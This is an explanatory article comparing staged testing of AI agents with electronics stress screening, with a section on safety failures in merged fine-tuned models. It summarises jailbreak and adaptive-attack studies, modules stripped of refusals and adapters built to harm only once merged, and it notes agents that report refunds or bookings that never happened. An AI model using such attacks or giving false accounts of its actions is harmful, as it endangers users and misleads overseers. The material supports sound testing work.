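# Testing AI Systems at Component, Scaffold and Deployment Level

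## The three levels at which an AI system can be tested

Developers build an AI product in stages and can test it at each one. Engineers call each stage a level of assembly, where the parts form something a tester can treat as a unit. The component is the smallest part that developers test alone, such as a trained model or a version of it adjusted for the job. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, consists of the prompts and software that turn a model into an agent, a system that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. Deployment means the complete product in use, with its settings, filters, users and connected systems such as databases. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish model, agent and deployed system in nearly the same way, and they count the human operators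 and their organisation as part of the deployed system.

Testing costs money at every level, so developers have to decide where to spend it. The rule in electronics manufacturing is to screen at the lowest level where screening is cost-effective, and to screen at more than one level. Screening means testing every item at one level to remove its flaws before the next level of assembly. Whether the rule suits products built around AI models depends on what kinds of flaws those products have and where the flaws first become visible.

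To illustrate the levels, suppose an online shop for household appliances wants an agent that answers customers' questions and pays refunds of up to $100.

### The component

The shop begins with a model, a program that computes an output (here, a reply) from an input (here, a customer's message). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a "system", which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat interface. The shop did not train the model and knows it mainly from its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring that lets people compare models. The model's maker has also done some red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour.

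The shop then adapts the model to its business by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, on 20,000 old support conversations. To save money, it trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that works alongside the original weights and leaves them unchanged. The shop can therefore run the same questions with and without the adapter and attribute any difference beyond chance to the adapter.

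The main advantage of testing at this level is control. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tester can set the whole conversation history, and even paste in the recorded result of an earlier action, before reading the model's response. But the tester cannot see whether the response led to anything. If the model replies "I have refunded $80 to your card", there is no card or payment system to check, so the tester can judge only the sentence. As Xiao and colleagues put it, a model test can therefore inform the evaluation of an agent but cannot establish how every agent that uses the model will behave.

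### The scaffold

To turn the model into an agent, the shop writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. These include the returns policy and the $100 limit. The shop also gives the model tools. A tool call is structured output that the scaffold executes as a command, for example to look up an order or send a payment. The shop then adds memory, a store of information from earlier steps or conversations that the scaffold can put back into the model's input.

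A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The scaffold joins the system prompt, the relevant memory and her message into one input and runs the model on it. The model outputs a call to the order database. The scaffold runs that query, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the payment tool. The loop continues until the model produces an ordinary reply. Testers call the whole sequence a trajectory.

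At this level a tester can check actions as well as words. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example very close to the shop's product. Its automatic checks cover whether the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. Other checks look in the database to see whether the refund went through and the ticket is closed, and a second model grades the reply for empathy and clarity. The database check matters because an agent can report that it has booked a flight, for example, when no reservation exists. Tests also need repeating, because one successful run is weak evidence. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

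Testers can also check a few parts at a time. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) lists tests for particular pairs of parts, which check whether the conversation continues after a restart and whether a question about company policy retrieves the right data. Since a model's output varies, testers may replace it with a prepared reply to make such a test repeatable. If they replace every part this way, they learn nothing about how the parts work together.

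Some faults occur only when the model runs inside a scaffold. Xiao and colleagues suggest holding the model fixed and varying how the scaffold keeps or summarises a failed tool result. In the shop's case, a payment might fail, the scaffold might drop the error message when it shortens the history to save space, and the final reply would then confirm a refund that never happened. A tester who gave the same model the full history might well see a correct answer.

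### Deployment

Before launch, the shop adds guardrails, which are filters that check the agent's inputs and outputs and block anything that breaks a rule, such as a reply containing another customer's address. It also connects the agent to the live payment system and assigns staff to approve refunds above $100.

Testers can rehearse part of this. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), recommends that they access the product as users do, with the same tools, filters and stored history, but in an environment cut off from live services. The guide also illustrates how the same weakness can cause different failures at different levels. A model that fabricates information may state a false historical fact. A customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may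 send the wrong refund or report an action it never took.

Other things become visible only after launch. Monitoring the live product shows how customers use it and reveals problems that prepared tests miss, but only after those problems have reached customers. The shop could also run an A/B test, giving two versions of the agent to different groups of real users and comparing the results. Anthropic notes that this takes days or weeks and gives little information about why one version did better. Richard and colleagues warn that approval tends to become routine as a system grows more reliable. Testing the agent without the staff who approve its actions cannot reveal this. An agent that stores what it encounters may also behave differently after a month, even if the shop has changed nothing.

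Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general finding that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. The term covers causes that call for quite different responses.

### Why a problem may first show at a higher level

An **integration flaw** exists only once the parts of a system are joined. For example, one update to an agent's memory might record a customer's flatmate as a delivery contact, and another might let recorded contacts change the bank account for refunds. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let the flatmate redirect the customer's refunds.

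Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for flaws of this sort in agents whose memory, prompts, skills and tools change with experience. They ran the agent with neither update in a pair, with each one alone and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe without the updates, and both safe and still useful with either one alone. In a simulated bank, 22 of the 157 remaining pairs led to unsafe behaviour when both updates were active. On another benchmark, with a much broader mix of tasks, 19 of 1,243 pairs did. The rate evidently depends heavily on which pairs the tester chooses, and all the experiments used a single model, so neither number is an estimate for agents in general. The experiments do show that such flaws arise without any attacker. Zhang and colleagues also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe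 together, although each update and each pair was safe.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that combining safe parts does not guarantee a safe whole. In its example, a forbidden result requires two capabilities and each of two agents has only one, so neither can reach the result alone, but together they can. The proof does not show that such failures are frequent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the risk in agents less to single tool calls than to their combination, because the model uses the output of one tool to select the next tool and generate its input.

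Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, prompts and tools each have *n* possible states, there are 3*n*² pairs and *n*³ triples of states from different parts. With ten states each, there are 30 states to test singly and 1,300 combinations.

A **latent flaw** was in the component all along, but the component's test was too weak or too narrow to reveal it. For example, the shop's adapter has learned from old conversations to promise refunds past the deadline whenever a customer mentions a lawyer. No benchmark question mentions a lawyer, so the promise first appears in live use, when a customer does.

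The shop can often identify such a flaw by replaying the exact input from the log through the model with and without the adapter. If the bad promise returns only with the adapter, the adapter is at fault. But in the flatmate's case, replay might also reproduce the harmful tool call, even though the model followed the rules it was given. The tester must therefore also check whether the component broke a requirement that already applied to it on its own.

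Sometimes the score changes between levels only because the test changed, which is a **measurement artefact**. For example, the shop tests the model on its refund rules with multiple-choice questions and the agent with free-text questions. The agent scores lower, although it applies the rules as well as the model did.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran the same benchmark items in multiple-choice and free-text formats and found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The scoring method changed too, since software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a second model judged the free text, so the gap reflects both changes. One scaffold in the study split questions into subtasks and dropped the answer options from most of the subtasks, with no indication that the format had changed. Comparing scores with and without that scaffold therefore also meant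 comparing two kinds of question.

Grading errors can distort a result just as badly. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the test was fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. The new scaffold may have made the agent more capable, so bad measurement may not explain the whole difference.

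Chance is another cause. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents had reported effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A higher-level test is closer to real use but may be too noisy to answer the question.

### What the diagnosis decides

The shop needs a higher-level test, with both memory and tools in place, to catch the flatmate's access to refunds. Improving the adapter's benchmark would not have revealed it. The shop should test for the promise to customers who mention lawyers at the component level, by adding threats and legal language to the questions, because the component test takes few resources to run and the shop may want to use the same adapter elsewhere. When only the score has fallen, the shop should fix the test and leave the agent unchanged.

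A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. If the shop adds an output filter to this one agent to fix the lawyer problem, every other product with the same adapter keeps the flaw. If it retrains a sound agent to recover points lost to a change of format, it may damage something that worked. Component tests are useful even after the complete product has failed. Singapore AISI gives the example of a data leak, where the safeguard that needs repair depends on whether the leak occurs during tool use or in the final output.

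This distinction also matters for the manufacturers' rule. Spending heavily on component tests, and using failures at higher levels to find what those tests lack, makes sense when most flaws are latent, but when most are integration flaws, component tests will pass parts that fail together. Richard and colleagues explain that staged testing lets testers rely on the assurance gained at the level below and examine only what the new level adds. This works if a component behaves inside the product much as it did alone, and if testers know how the parts interact. In conventional engineering, a written specification fixes the connection between two parts in advance. The connection between two agents is text that one generates at run time and the other interprets, and Richard and colleagues argue that this makes both conditions less likely to hold.

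## Screening electronics at the lowest level and at several levels

The U.S. Army, Navy, and Air Force's *Tri-Service Environmental Stress Screening Guidelines* (1993) give a clear version of the manufacturers' rule for electronics. They state that screening is more cost-effective "at the lowest level possible and at more than one level". Screening early helps because repairs are cheaper at low levels. Screening again at higher levels helps because every step of assembly can add flaws that no earlier screen could have found.

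### How heat and vibration reveal hidden flaws

Environmental stress screening exposes equipment to stress, usually heat cycling and vibration, so that hidden flaws turn into failures that a test can detect. For example, a cracked solder joint may carry current normally on the test bench. Repeated heating and cooling makes the materials around it expand and contract at different rates, and the crack grows until the joint breaks, before the equipment reaches the customer. Random vibration, which shakes the equipment at many frequencies at once, is better at finding loose hardware and pinched wires.

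The U.S. Army, Navy, and Air Force describe screening as a process, not a pass-or-fail test. They encourage failures in the factory, because engineers can then find and correct the cause. They want manufacturers to screen every item at first, including repaired ones. The stress does not have to resemble the conditions of use, but it must stay within what a sound item can withstand. Repeated screening can wear out good equipment, so they allow no more than five exposures to vibration.

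Stress screening finds a flaw only if a test detects the resulting failure. *Environmental Stress Screening (ESS) Guide* (Homer, 1989), a handbook for the US Army, gives the example of a broken joint that opens in the cold and closes again at room temperature. A test after the screen would miss it, and the equipment might then fail on a cold day in the field. *RADC Guide to Environmental Stress Screening* (Florentino, 1986), written for an Air Force research centre, therefore multiplies the probability that the stress turns a flaw into a failure by the probability that the test detects the failure. If these are 90% and 80%, the whole screen has a 72% chance of catching a flaw.

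### Why manufacturers usually screen at two or three levels

The lowest level of assembly in electronics is the single part, such as a resistor or a chip. Parts make up a circuit board, boards make up a unit (typically a closed box with one job, such as a radio transmitter), and units make up a system.

Homer gives typical repair costs from the 1980s. Replacing a bad part costs $1 to $5 before assembly, $30 to $50 once it is on a board, $250 to $500 in a unit and $500 to $1,000 in a system. A failure in the field costs $5,000 to $15,000 in total. The cost rises because technicians have to find the fault, take the equipment apart, then reassemble and retest it, often while production waits. Early discovery also makes it easier to prevent the next flaw, since the workers responsible still remember what they did.

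Even a small share of flawed parts can leave most assembled boards with at least one. In Florentino's example, a board has 150 parts, each with a 1% chance of being flawed. Such boards have 1.5 flawed parts on average, and only about 20% have none.

Even equipment built from perfect parts can be defective, because workers may install a part the wrong way round, let solder bridge two contacts or damage a chip with static electricity. The U.S. Army, Navy, and Air Force attribute about two thirds of the failures found in screening to workmanship, and the rest to bad parts and poor design. Schafer, Gray and colleagues (1978) had already pointed out in *Electronic Equipment Screening and Debugging Techniques* that removing every defect at one level does not guarantee that the next level will be free of defects.

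Manufacturers therefore usually screen at two or three levels. The lower-level screens remove flaws in parts and boards, so most failures at the higher levels come from later assembly work. Technicians can usually fix these failures without taking the equipment apart down to the boards.

Screens at lower levels of assembly can also be harsher. The starting values in the 1993 guidelines are 20 to 40 cycles between −50°C and 75°C for a board, and 12 to 20 cycles between −40°C and 60°C for a system. Homer explains that equipment becomes easier to damage as assembly proceeds, so the stress has to be reduced.

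Limited evidence suggests that early screens help. Homer cites a 1984 study by the Institute of Environmental Sciences, in which failures during unit tests fell by 27% to 70% after manufacturers began to screen boards. This shows that board screens caught some flaws that unit tests would otherwise have found, but not how many fewer flaws reached users. Schafer and colleagues built a computer model to select the cheapest sequence of screens over four levels, from circuit cards to systems. They searched the literature for detection rates but found little data. Unless the user has a better number, the model assumes that the test equipment detects 75% of failures.

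### Advice for a maker who can afford only one level

The U.S. Army, Navy, and Air Force advise manufacturers who can use temperature cycling to screen at only one level to screen units. They compare units directly with circuit boards and complete systems, but not with individual parts, which they leave to other publications.

The guidelines do not give the reason, but other passages in them suggest one. A unit already contains the flaws from most of the assembly work. It also usually works on its own, so testers can switch it on and monitor it during the screen, which is seldom practical for a board. In industry experience with random vibration, the screen finds about half of the defects with the power off, and 70% to 80% with the power on but the outputs inactive.

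The advice to screen at the lowest possible level therefore applies to makers who will screen again later. If a maker screens only once, it is more important to do so after the flaws have been introduced.

### Checking a screen with seeded faults

A maker cannot judge a screen just by counting failures. Florentino notes that a low count may mean the equipment is good or the screen is weak. A high count may mean the equipment has many flaws or the screen is breaking sound items.

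One solution is to plant known faults and see whether the screen detects them. In their guidelines, the U.S. Army, Navy, and Air Force suggest faults such as nicked wires, badly soldered joints and connectors that are not fully plugged in. Engineers then increase the vibration until these faults turn into failures. The guidelines call for at least ten faults, ideally ones that an ordinary functional test would miss. They list the difficulty of planting realistic faults as a drawback.

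Ten seeded faults may be enough to set the strength of a screen, but they give only a rough estimate of its detection rate. If a screen finds eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. This interval applies only to flaws that resemble the seeded ones.

### Counting the flaws that escape

Once a maker has an estimate of the detection rate, the number of escapes follows from simple arithmetic. Florentino multiplies the flaws that enter a screen by the share that the screen misses, and repeats this at each level after adding the new flaws. For level *i*:

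Eᵢ = (Eᵢ₋₁ + Nᵢ) × (1 − dᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the number of flaws that escape from level *i*, Eᵢ₋₁ is the number that escaped from the level below, Nᵢ is the number introduced at level *i*, and dᵢ is the detection rate. If a level has no screen, dᵢ is zero and every flaw passes through. In an AI product, Nᵢ would include integration flaws, such as the pair of memory updates that gave the flatmate access to refunds.

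Suppose a batch of parts contains 50 flaws, assembly adds 20 more, and each screen detects 80% of the flaws present.

| Where the maker screens | Flaws found in parts | Flaws found in the assembly | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts only | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Assembly only | 0 | 56 | 14 |
| Both | 40 | 24 | 6 |

Screening only the parts leaves 10 of the original flaws and all 20 new ones, for a total of 30. Screening only the assembly leaves 20% of all 70 flaws, or 14. With both screens, the second screen misses 20% of the 30 flaws left after the first, or 6.

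If a maker can use only one screen, screening the assembly is the better choice here, even though most of the flaws were in the parts. Screening only the parts lets 30 flaws escape, and screening only the assembly lets fewer escape unless its detection rate falls below about 57%. If assembly added no flaws, both options would let the same number escape, and screening the parts would be the better choice because repairs would be cheaper.

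### When a lower test pays for itself

Fewer escapes do not settle whether a lower test is worth its price. It pays if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *S*

where *c* is the cost of testing one item, *p* is the probability that the item has a flaw, *d* is the detection rate and *S* is the repair cost saved by finding the flaw early.

The saving depends on what would have happened to the flaw otherwise. Suppose the 50 flawed parts are in a batch of 10,000, so that *p* is 0.5%. Repairs cost $3 at the part level, $40 in the assembly and $5,000 in the field. Without the part screen, a flaw has an 80% chance of costing $40 and a 20% chance of costing $5,000, or $1,032 on average. Repairing it at the part level costs $3, so *S* is $1,029. The part screen pays if it costs less than 0.005 × 0.8 × $1,029, or about $4.12 per part. Nearly all of this value comes from preventing field failures that the assembly screen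 would have missed.

Florentino applies a similar test to a whole screening programme. He divides its total cost by the number of defects removed and compares the result with the cost of a field repair, which he takes to be $1,000. If it costs $10,000 to remove a defect in the factory and $5,000 to repair one in the field, the programme does not pay for itself. A buyer may still want it for a critical mission, where reliability matters more than money.

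The default numbers in Homer's cost model describe 5,000 items worth $800 each. The average field failure costs $748.33, which combines false alarms, items beyond repair and items that technicians can fix. Heat cycling costs $145,700, or $29.14 per item, for equipment, a preliminary survey and the screening itself. It finds 80% of the flaws. Each flaw found costs another $263.75 for analysis, repair and a second screening, so finding it in the factory instead of the field saves $484.58. Heat cycling therefore breaks even at 29.14 ÷ (0.8 × 484.58), or about 0.075 flaws per item, which is about one flaw in every 13 items.

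Vibration costs $36.40 per item in the same model and finds the other 20% of the flaws. It breaks even only at about 0.375 flaws per item. If the true number is 0.3, heat cycling saves about $436,000 over the whole lot, while vibration loses about $36,000. Homer compares the total cost of all the screens with the cost of letting every flaw fail in the field. That comparison gives a saving of about $399,000 for the whole programme, which hides the loss on vibration. A maker therefore needs to apply the break-even rule to each added test separately.

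These results are sensitive to the cost of a field failure. The default of $748.33 is far below the $5,000 to $15,000 that the same guide gives elsewhere. At $5,000, heat cycling breaks even at about 0.008 flaws per item and vibration at about 0.04, so both would easily pay for themselves. The model counts only flawed parts, but vibration also finds assembly errors, so the default numbers understate its value.

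The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a simpler rule in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). A manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a flawed part into an assembly. It should inspect every part if the share of flawed parts is above this ratio, and none if the share is below it. If inspecting a part costs 50 cents and a failure costs $50, the dividing line is 1%.

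Deming's rule is the break-even rule with a detection rate of 100%. If the inspection finds only 80% of flawed parts, the break-even point in the example rises to 1.25%. The rule applies to a stable process, in which the share of flawed parts varies only by chance. A sample from such a process doesn't show which of the remaining parts are flawed, so inspecting only some of them is never the cheapest choice. The U.S. Army, Navy, and Air Force do allow sampling once production is steady, but its purpose is to show whether the process has changed. If it has, the maker goes back to screening every item.

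### Assumptions that may not hold for AI

Manufacturers screen each board because one may have a bad joint and the next may not. But every copy of a trained model has the same weights. If the online shop's adapter promises late refunds to customers who mention a lawyer, it does so in every product that uses it. Testers therefore need to examine only one copy, but any flaw they miss is in every copy. The meaning of *p* also changes to the probability that the model has the flaw at all, which testers cannot estimate by counting bad copies in earlier batches. The closest equivalent in electronics is a design fault, for which manufacturers run separate tests during development.

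Another assumption is that stress reveals flaws. Heat and vibration speed up a failure that would probably have happened later. A model's weights do not wear out, so a harder question cannot bring a failure forward in the same way. The question reveals a flaw only if it contains whatever triggers the flaw, such as the mention of a lawyer. Red-teaming may find such triggers, but it may also find failures that no customer would cause.

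The case for early testing also depends on repairs costing more at each successive level. Whether they do is uncertain in software and AI, because a developer can often change a prompt or a filter without taking anything apart.

Finally, the escape formula assumes that successive tests miss different flaws. In the example, the assembly screen finds 80% of the flawed parts that the part screen missed, as if those flaws were no harder to find than the others. This assumption is more plausible in electronics, where a maker can combine different stresses. The U.S. Army, Navy, and Air Force report cases in which a very small flaw survived vibration and then showed up during heat cycling. But if the shop asks the model and later the agent the same questions, both tests will probably miss the lawyer problem.

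In the worst case, the assembly test misses exactly the flawed parts that the part test missed. All 10 of those flaws then escape, along with 4 of the 20 new ones, for a total of 14, the same as with the assembly test alone. The part test now saves only the difference between a $3 repair and a $40 repair, so the most it is worth paying for the test falls from $4.12 to about 15 cents per part.

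## Fine-tuned modules merged into one model

A developer may start by joining modules inside the model itself. Suppose the shop's support team has trained one module on refund rules, and its fraud team has trained another to refuse suspicious requests. The shop could run them as two models and pay for both, or it could merge their weights into a single model, which costs no more to run than either module and needs no further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream part of model development.

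Each module can pass its own test before the merge, and testers can then examine the merged model as a new unit. Merging is therefore a level of assembly, and experiments with it show which flaws testers can catch by testing the modules separately.

### How a merge works

The modules need to start from the same base model, which Song and Zheng call the most important condition for merging. Fine-tuning usually changes the base weights only slightly, so a given weight keeps roughly the same role in every module. In two networks trained separately from scratch, weights in the same position may have unrelated roles, and averaging them usually ruins both networks.

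For each module, the developer subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. The result is a task vector, which lists how much fine-tuning changed each weight:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Here θ₀ stands for the base weights and θᵢ for the weights of module *i*. The developer then scales each task vector by a chosen factor λᵢ and adds them all to the base:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

This plain form is called task arithmetic. Averaging the modules is the special case where the factors are equal and sum to 1.

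Suppose the shop's model had only two weights, both 1.0 in the base. Fine-tuning on refunds moves them to (1.4, 1.0), and fine-tuning on fraud moves them to (0.7, 1.2), so the task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (−0.3, 0.2). With both factors at 1, the sum is (0.1, 0.2) and the merged weights are (1.1, 1.2). The second weight keeps the whole change from the fraud module. The first weight rises by 0.1, which matches neither the refund module's increase of 0.4 nor the fraud module's decrease of 0.3.

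Researchers call this loss of performance "interference" and have devised methods to reduce it. One method, TIES, drops the smallest changes and, where the remaining changes have opposite signs, keeps only those with the sign that has the larger total. In the example, it would keep the 0.4 and discard the −0.3. Another method, DARE, drops a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

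### Merges that pass fixed prompts and fail under attack

An early paper on the safety of merging, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024), found that popular merging methods pass on a module's unsafe behaviour along with its skill. Most later work on this problem measured safety with a fixed list of harmful prompts, each sent once.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, examined whether such a test is strong enough. For their benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, they built 120 merged models on three bases: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. To each base they added either a maths module or an "uncensored" module, which had been altered to remove its tendency to refuse. They used four merging methods and five scaling factors. They tested every merged model on 400 harmful requests as fixed prompts. On a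 selection of the models, they also ran adaptive attacks, which search for wording that works against the particular model, using 50 of those requests chosen at random.

The measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a system gives a harmful response. Two other models classified each response, and an attack counted as successful only if both classified the response as unsafe. This rule matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 100 responses.

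The maths merges of Qwen and Llama both looked safe on fixed prompts. Attacks succeeded 8% to 18% of the time on Qwen and 6% to 8% on Llama, less often than on the unmerged bases. One adaptive attack succeeded 28% to 38% of the time on Qwen and 6% to 12% on Llama. A second, stronger adaptive attack succeeded 66% to 76% of the time on Qwen and 22% to 24% on Llama. Mistral had already failed on fixed prompts, and the adaptive attack barely raised the success rate.

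With only 50 requests, individual results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 28%, for example, runs from 17% to 42%. But Qwen also did worse than Llama under a third attack. Ma and colleagues had planned to report a general gap between fixed prompts and adaptive attacks only if it averaged more than 15 percentage points. It averaged about 20 points on Qwen, 3 on Llama and 1 on Mistral, so they concluded instead that results on fixed prompts do not predict resistance to attack.

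The adaptive attack took about three hours per model, while the fixed prompts took minutes. But the attack that exposed Qwen's weakness most clearly used public templates and did not adapt to the model. It needs six responses for each of 50 requests, or 300 in total, fewer than the 400 in the fixed-prompt test. Better-chosen questions would have revealed the weakness with little or no extra testing.

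### A weakness inherited from the base

Ma and colleagues then extended the comparison to three more bases, for a total of six, with one representative maths merge on each new base. The table gives the template attack's success rates before and after the maths merge for four of the six bases.

| Base | Fixed prompts, unmerged | Fixed prompts, merged | Attack, unmerged | Attack, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
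| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

Google's Gemma looked the safest of the six models on fixed prompts, but the attack worked on 64% of requests before the merge and 60% after it. The smaller Qwen model was also as weak before maths was added as it was afterwards. In both cases, the weakness is a latent flaw in the base model. The larger Qwen model is a less clear case, because the attack succeeded on eight more of the 50 requests after the merge, so merging may have made the weakness worse.

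Running the fixed prompts again on the merged model would still miss an inherited flaw. But one attack test on the unmerged 7B Qwen model would have given warning about all 40 merges built on it, which is the manufacturers' argument for screening at the lowest level.

The design of the study also favours this conclusion. Each merged model adds a single task vector to a base, so there is no second module for it to interfere with. With a scaling factor of 1, task arithmetic gives back the fine-tuned module. On Mistral, the maths merge at that setting raised the success rate on fixed prompts from 48% to 65%, and a test of the maths module alone would have shown the same rise.

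Adding an unsafe module can make a model unsafe even if the base model passes its tests. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, resisted the template attack, but adding an uncensored module raised the attack's success rate from 16% to 72%. Testing such modules directly usually exposes them. Five of six public versions of Qwen with refusals removed gave harmful responses to between 42% and 68% of the fixed prompts.

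Ma and colleagues also tried a screen that needs no prompts. It calculates how much of a task vector lies in the directions that separate the base model from one known uncensored version. Task vectors for ordinary skills such as maths, law and medicine scored about 0.001 out of 1. Of the five harmful versions, the one made by the same method as the known uncensored version scored 0.99, two scored about 0.3, and the other two scored about the same as ordinary skills. The screen takes little compute but misses flaws that a few direct questions would find.

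### A refusal module that overwrote a classifier

Two modules that each work alone can still fail when combined. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. One copy learned to classify medical prompts into four levels of harm. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers merged the two with equal weight, using four methods. The table shows the modules and three of the merges; the fourth method gave almost the same result as averaging.

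| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser alone | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Merging preserved refusal almost fully but nearly eliminated classification. This is an integration flaw, because the classifier worked until the researchers merged it with the refusal module. All four merged models scored below chance on classification, which suggests that many responses did not contain a usable harm level. The unmerged base model scored only 0.3%, so a low score may partly mean that a model has not learned the required answer format. A product that relies on the harm level would fail whether the model had lost the format or the ability to judge harm, but the format might be easier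 to restore.

The two modules' task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 (0 means a right angle and −1 means exactly opposite). This rules out the obvious explanation, that the modules pushed the weights in opposite directions overall. But the refuser's changes were four to five times larger than the classifier's in every layer. The refuser had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 for the classifier. Where the two modules did change a weight in opposite directions, TIES kept the refuser's direction 73.5% of the time.

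A second example with two weights shows that a large change can do damage even when it is at right angles to the other change. Suppose the classifier changes the weights by (1, 0) and the refuser changes them by (0, 5). Classification works when the first weight's change minus 0.3 times the second's is positive. The classifier alone gives 1. After the merge the result is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, and classification fails. If the refuser had changed the second weight by only 1, the result would be 0.7 and classification would still work. Each unit of the refuser's change harms classification only slightly, but the harm grows with the size of the change.

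Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a general version of this argument. If two task vectors are at right angles and the first is δ times as long as the second, the cosine similarity between their sum and the first is

δ ÷ √(1 + δ²)

For a refuser 4.5 times as large as the classifier, δ is about 0.22, and the merged change has a similarity of about 0.22 with the classifier's vector and 0.98 with the refuser's. In image-recognition experiments, Yoshida and colleagues found that one oversized vector among eight reduced accuracy by up to 14%. They could recover most of the lost accuracy by shrinking the oversized vector before the merge and briefly retraining its module to restore its skill.

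*PACT* (2026) describes a related cause. A task may depend on a base weight that its own fine-tuning hardly changed. The task vector doesn't show that the weight matters, so a large change from another module can overwrite that weight.

Choudhary and colleagues tested their explanation by retraining the refuser on only 9,000 examples, which made large weight changes about 40 times rarer. If the size of the weight changes were the whole cause, classification should have recovered. It stayed at or below 10.5% under three of the four merging methods. It rose to 20.0% under DARE with TIES, but refusal fell to 29.2%. The smaller training set also made the refuser weaker before merging, so the experiment changed two things at once. Size probably contributed to the collapse, but a cleaner test would rescale the original task vectors to equal length and merge them again. The evidence also comes from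 a single pair of modules on one very small model, always merged with equal weights.

A developer can compare the sizes of two task vectors before merging them, and a fivefold difference is a useful warning. But the retrained refuser shows that a smaller difference doesn't guarantee a successful merge, so only testing the merged model could have determined whether classification still worked. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that an attacker can also build modules that look harmless alone but cause harm once merged.

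### Better modules can make worse merges

A module that scores higher on its own tasks can produce a worse merged model. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained language modules for different lengths of time and merged those with equal training. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the modules' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the merged model's accuracy fell by at least 2.4 points with every method except plain averaging, which did worse overall. They argue that late in training a module mostly memorises a few difficult examples, and that merging loses most of this knowledge while the extra weight changes interfere with other modules.

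The pattern does not always hold. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged five modules, one each for maths, code, following instructions, several languages and safety. They used larger and newer language models and found that long training hurt averaging but helped TIES.

Their safety results show how much can depend on the merge itself. With the largest model, merged versions refused between 6% and 68.5% of harmful requests, depending on the merging method and the length of training. Some of that range comes from differences between the modules. But with the same modules, each trained for three times the length that was best for it individually, averaging gave a refusal rate of 17% and TIES gave 68.5%, so testing the safety module alone could not have predicted both results.

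In SkillSafe-Bench, by contrast, the choice among four merging methods changed the success rate on fixed prompts by at most about 3.5 points on the two safer base models, probably because those merges added just one task vector. The method matters much more when several modules make conflicting changes to the same weights.

### Merges that keep or restore safety

Merging does not always reduce safety. When Ma and colleagues added a code module to Qwen, the attack success rate was 24% on fixed prompts and 50% under an adaptive attack, compared with 20% and 48% for the base model. The maths merges appeared to make Qwen and Llama safer on fixed prompts, but this was largely a measurement artefact. Most of the apparent improvement came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the judges had counted some responses as harmful even though a standard check found no word-for-word copying.

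Other merges are designed to improve safety. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) addresses the common problem that fine-tuning on a harmless task can weaken refusals. It finds the layers that have drifted away from safe behaviour and merges only those with the same layers of a safety-trained version. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 on maths raised its share of harmful responses on one benchmark from 11.3% to 28.3%, and the selective merge lowered it to 8.8% with no loss of accuracy in maths. A simpler approach is to merge the weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the task.

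The merging method can determine the outcome here too. *LED-Merging* (2025) combined a safety-trained version of Mistral with a maths version. Task arithmetic gave an attack success rate of 55.75% and TIES gave 62%, both worse than the original model's 54.75%. A method that identifies and separates the conflicting weights gave 16%.

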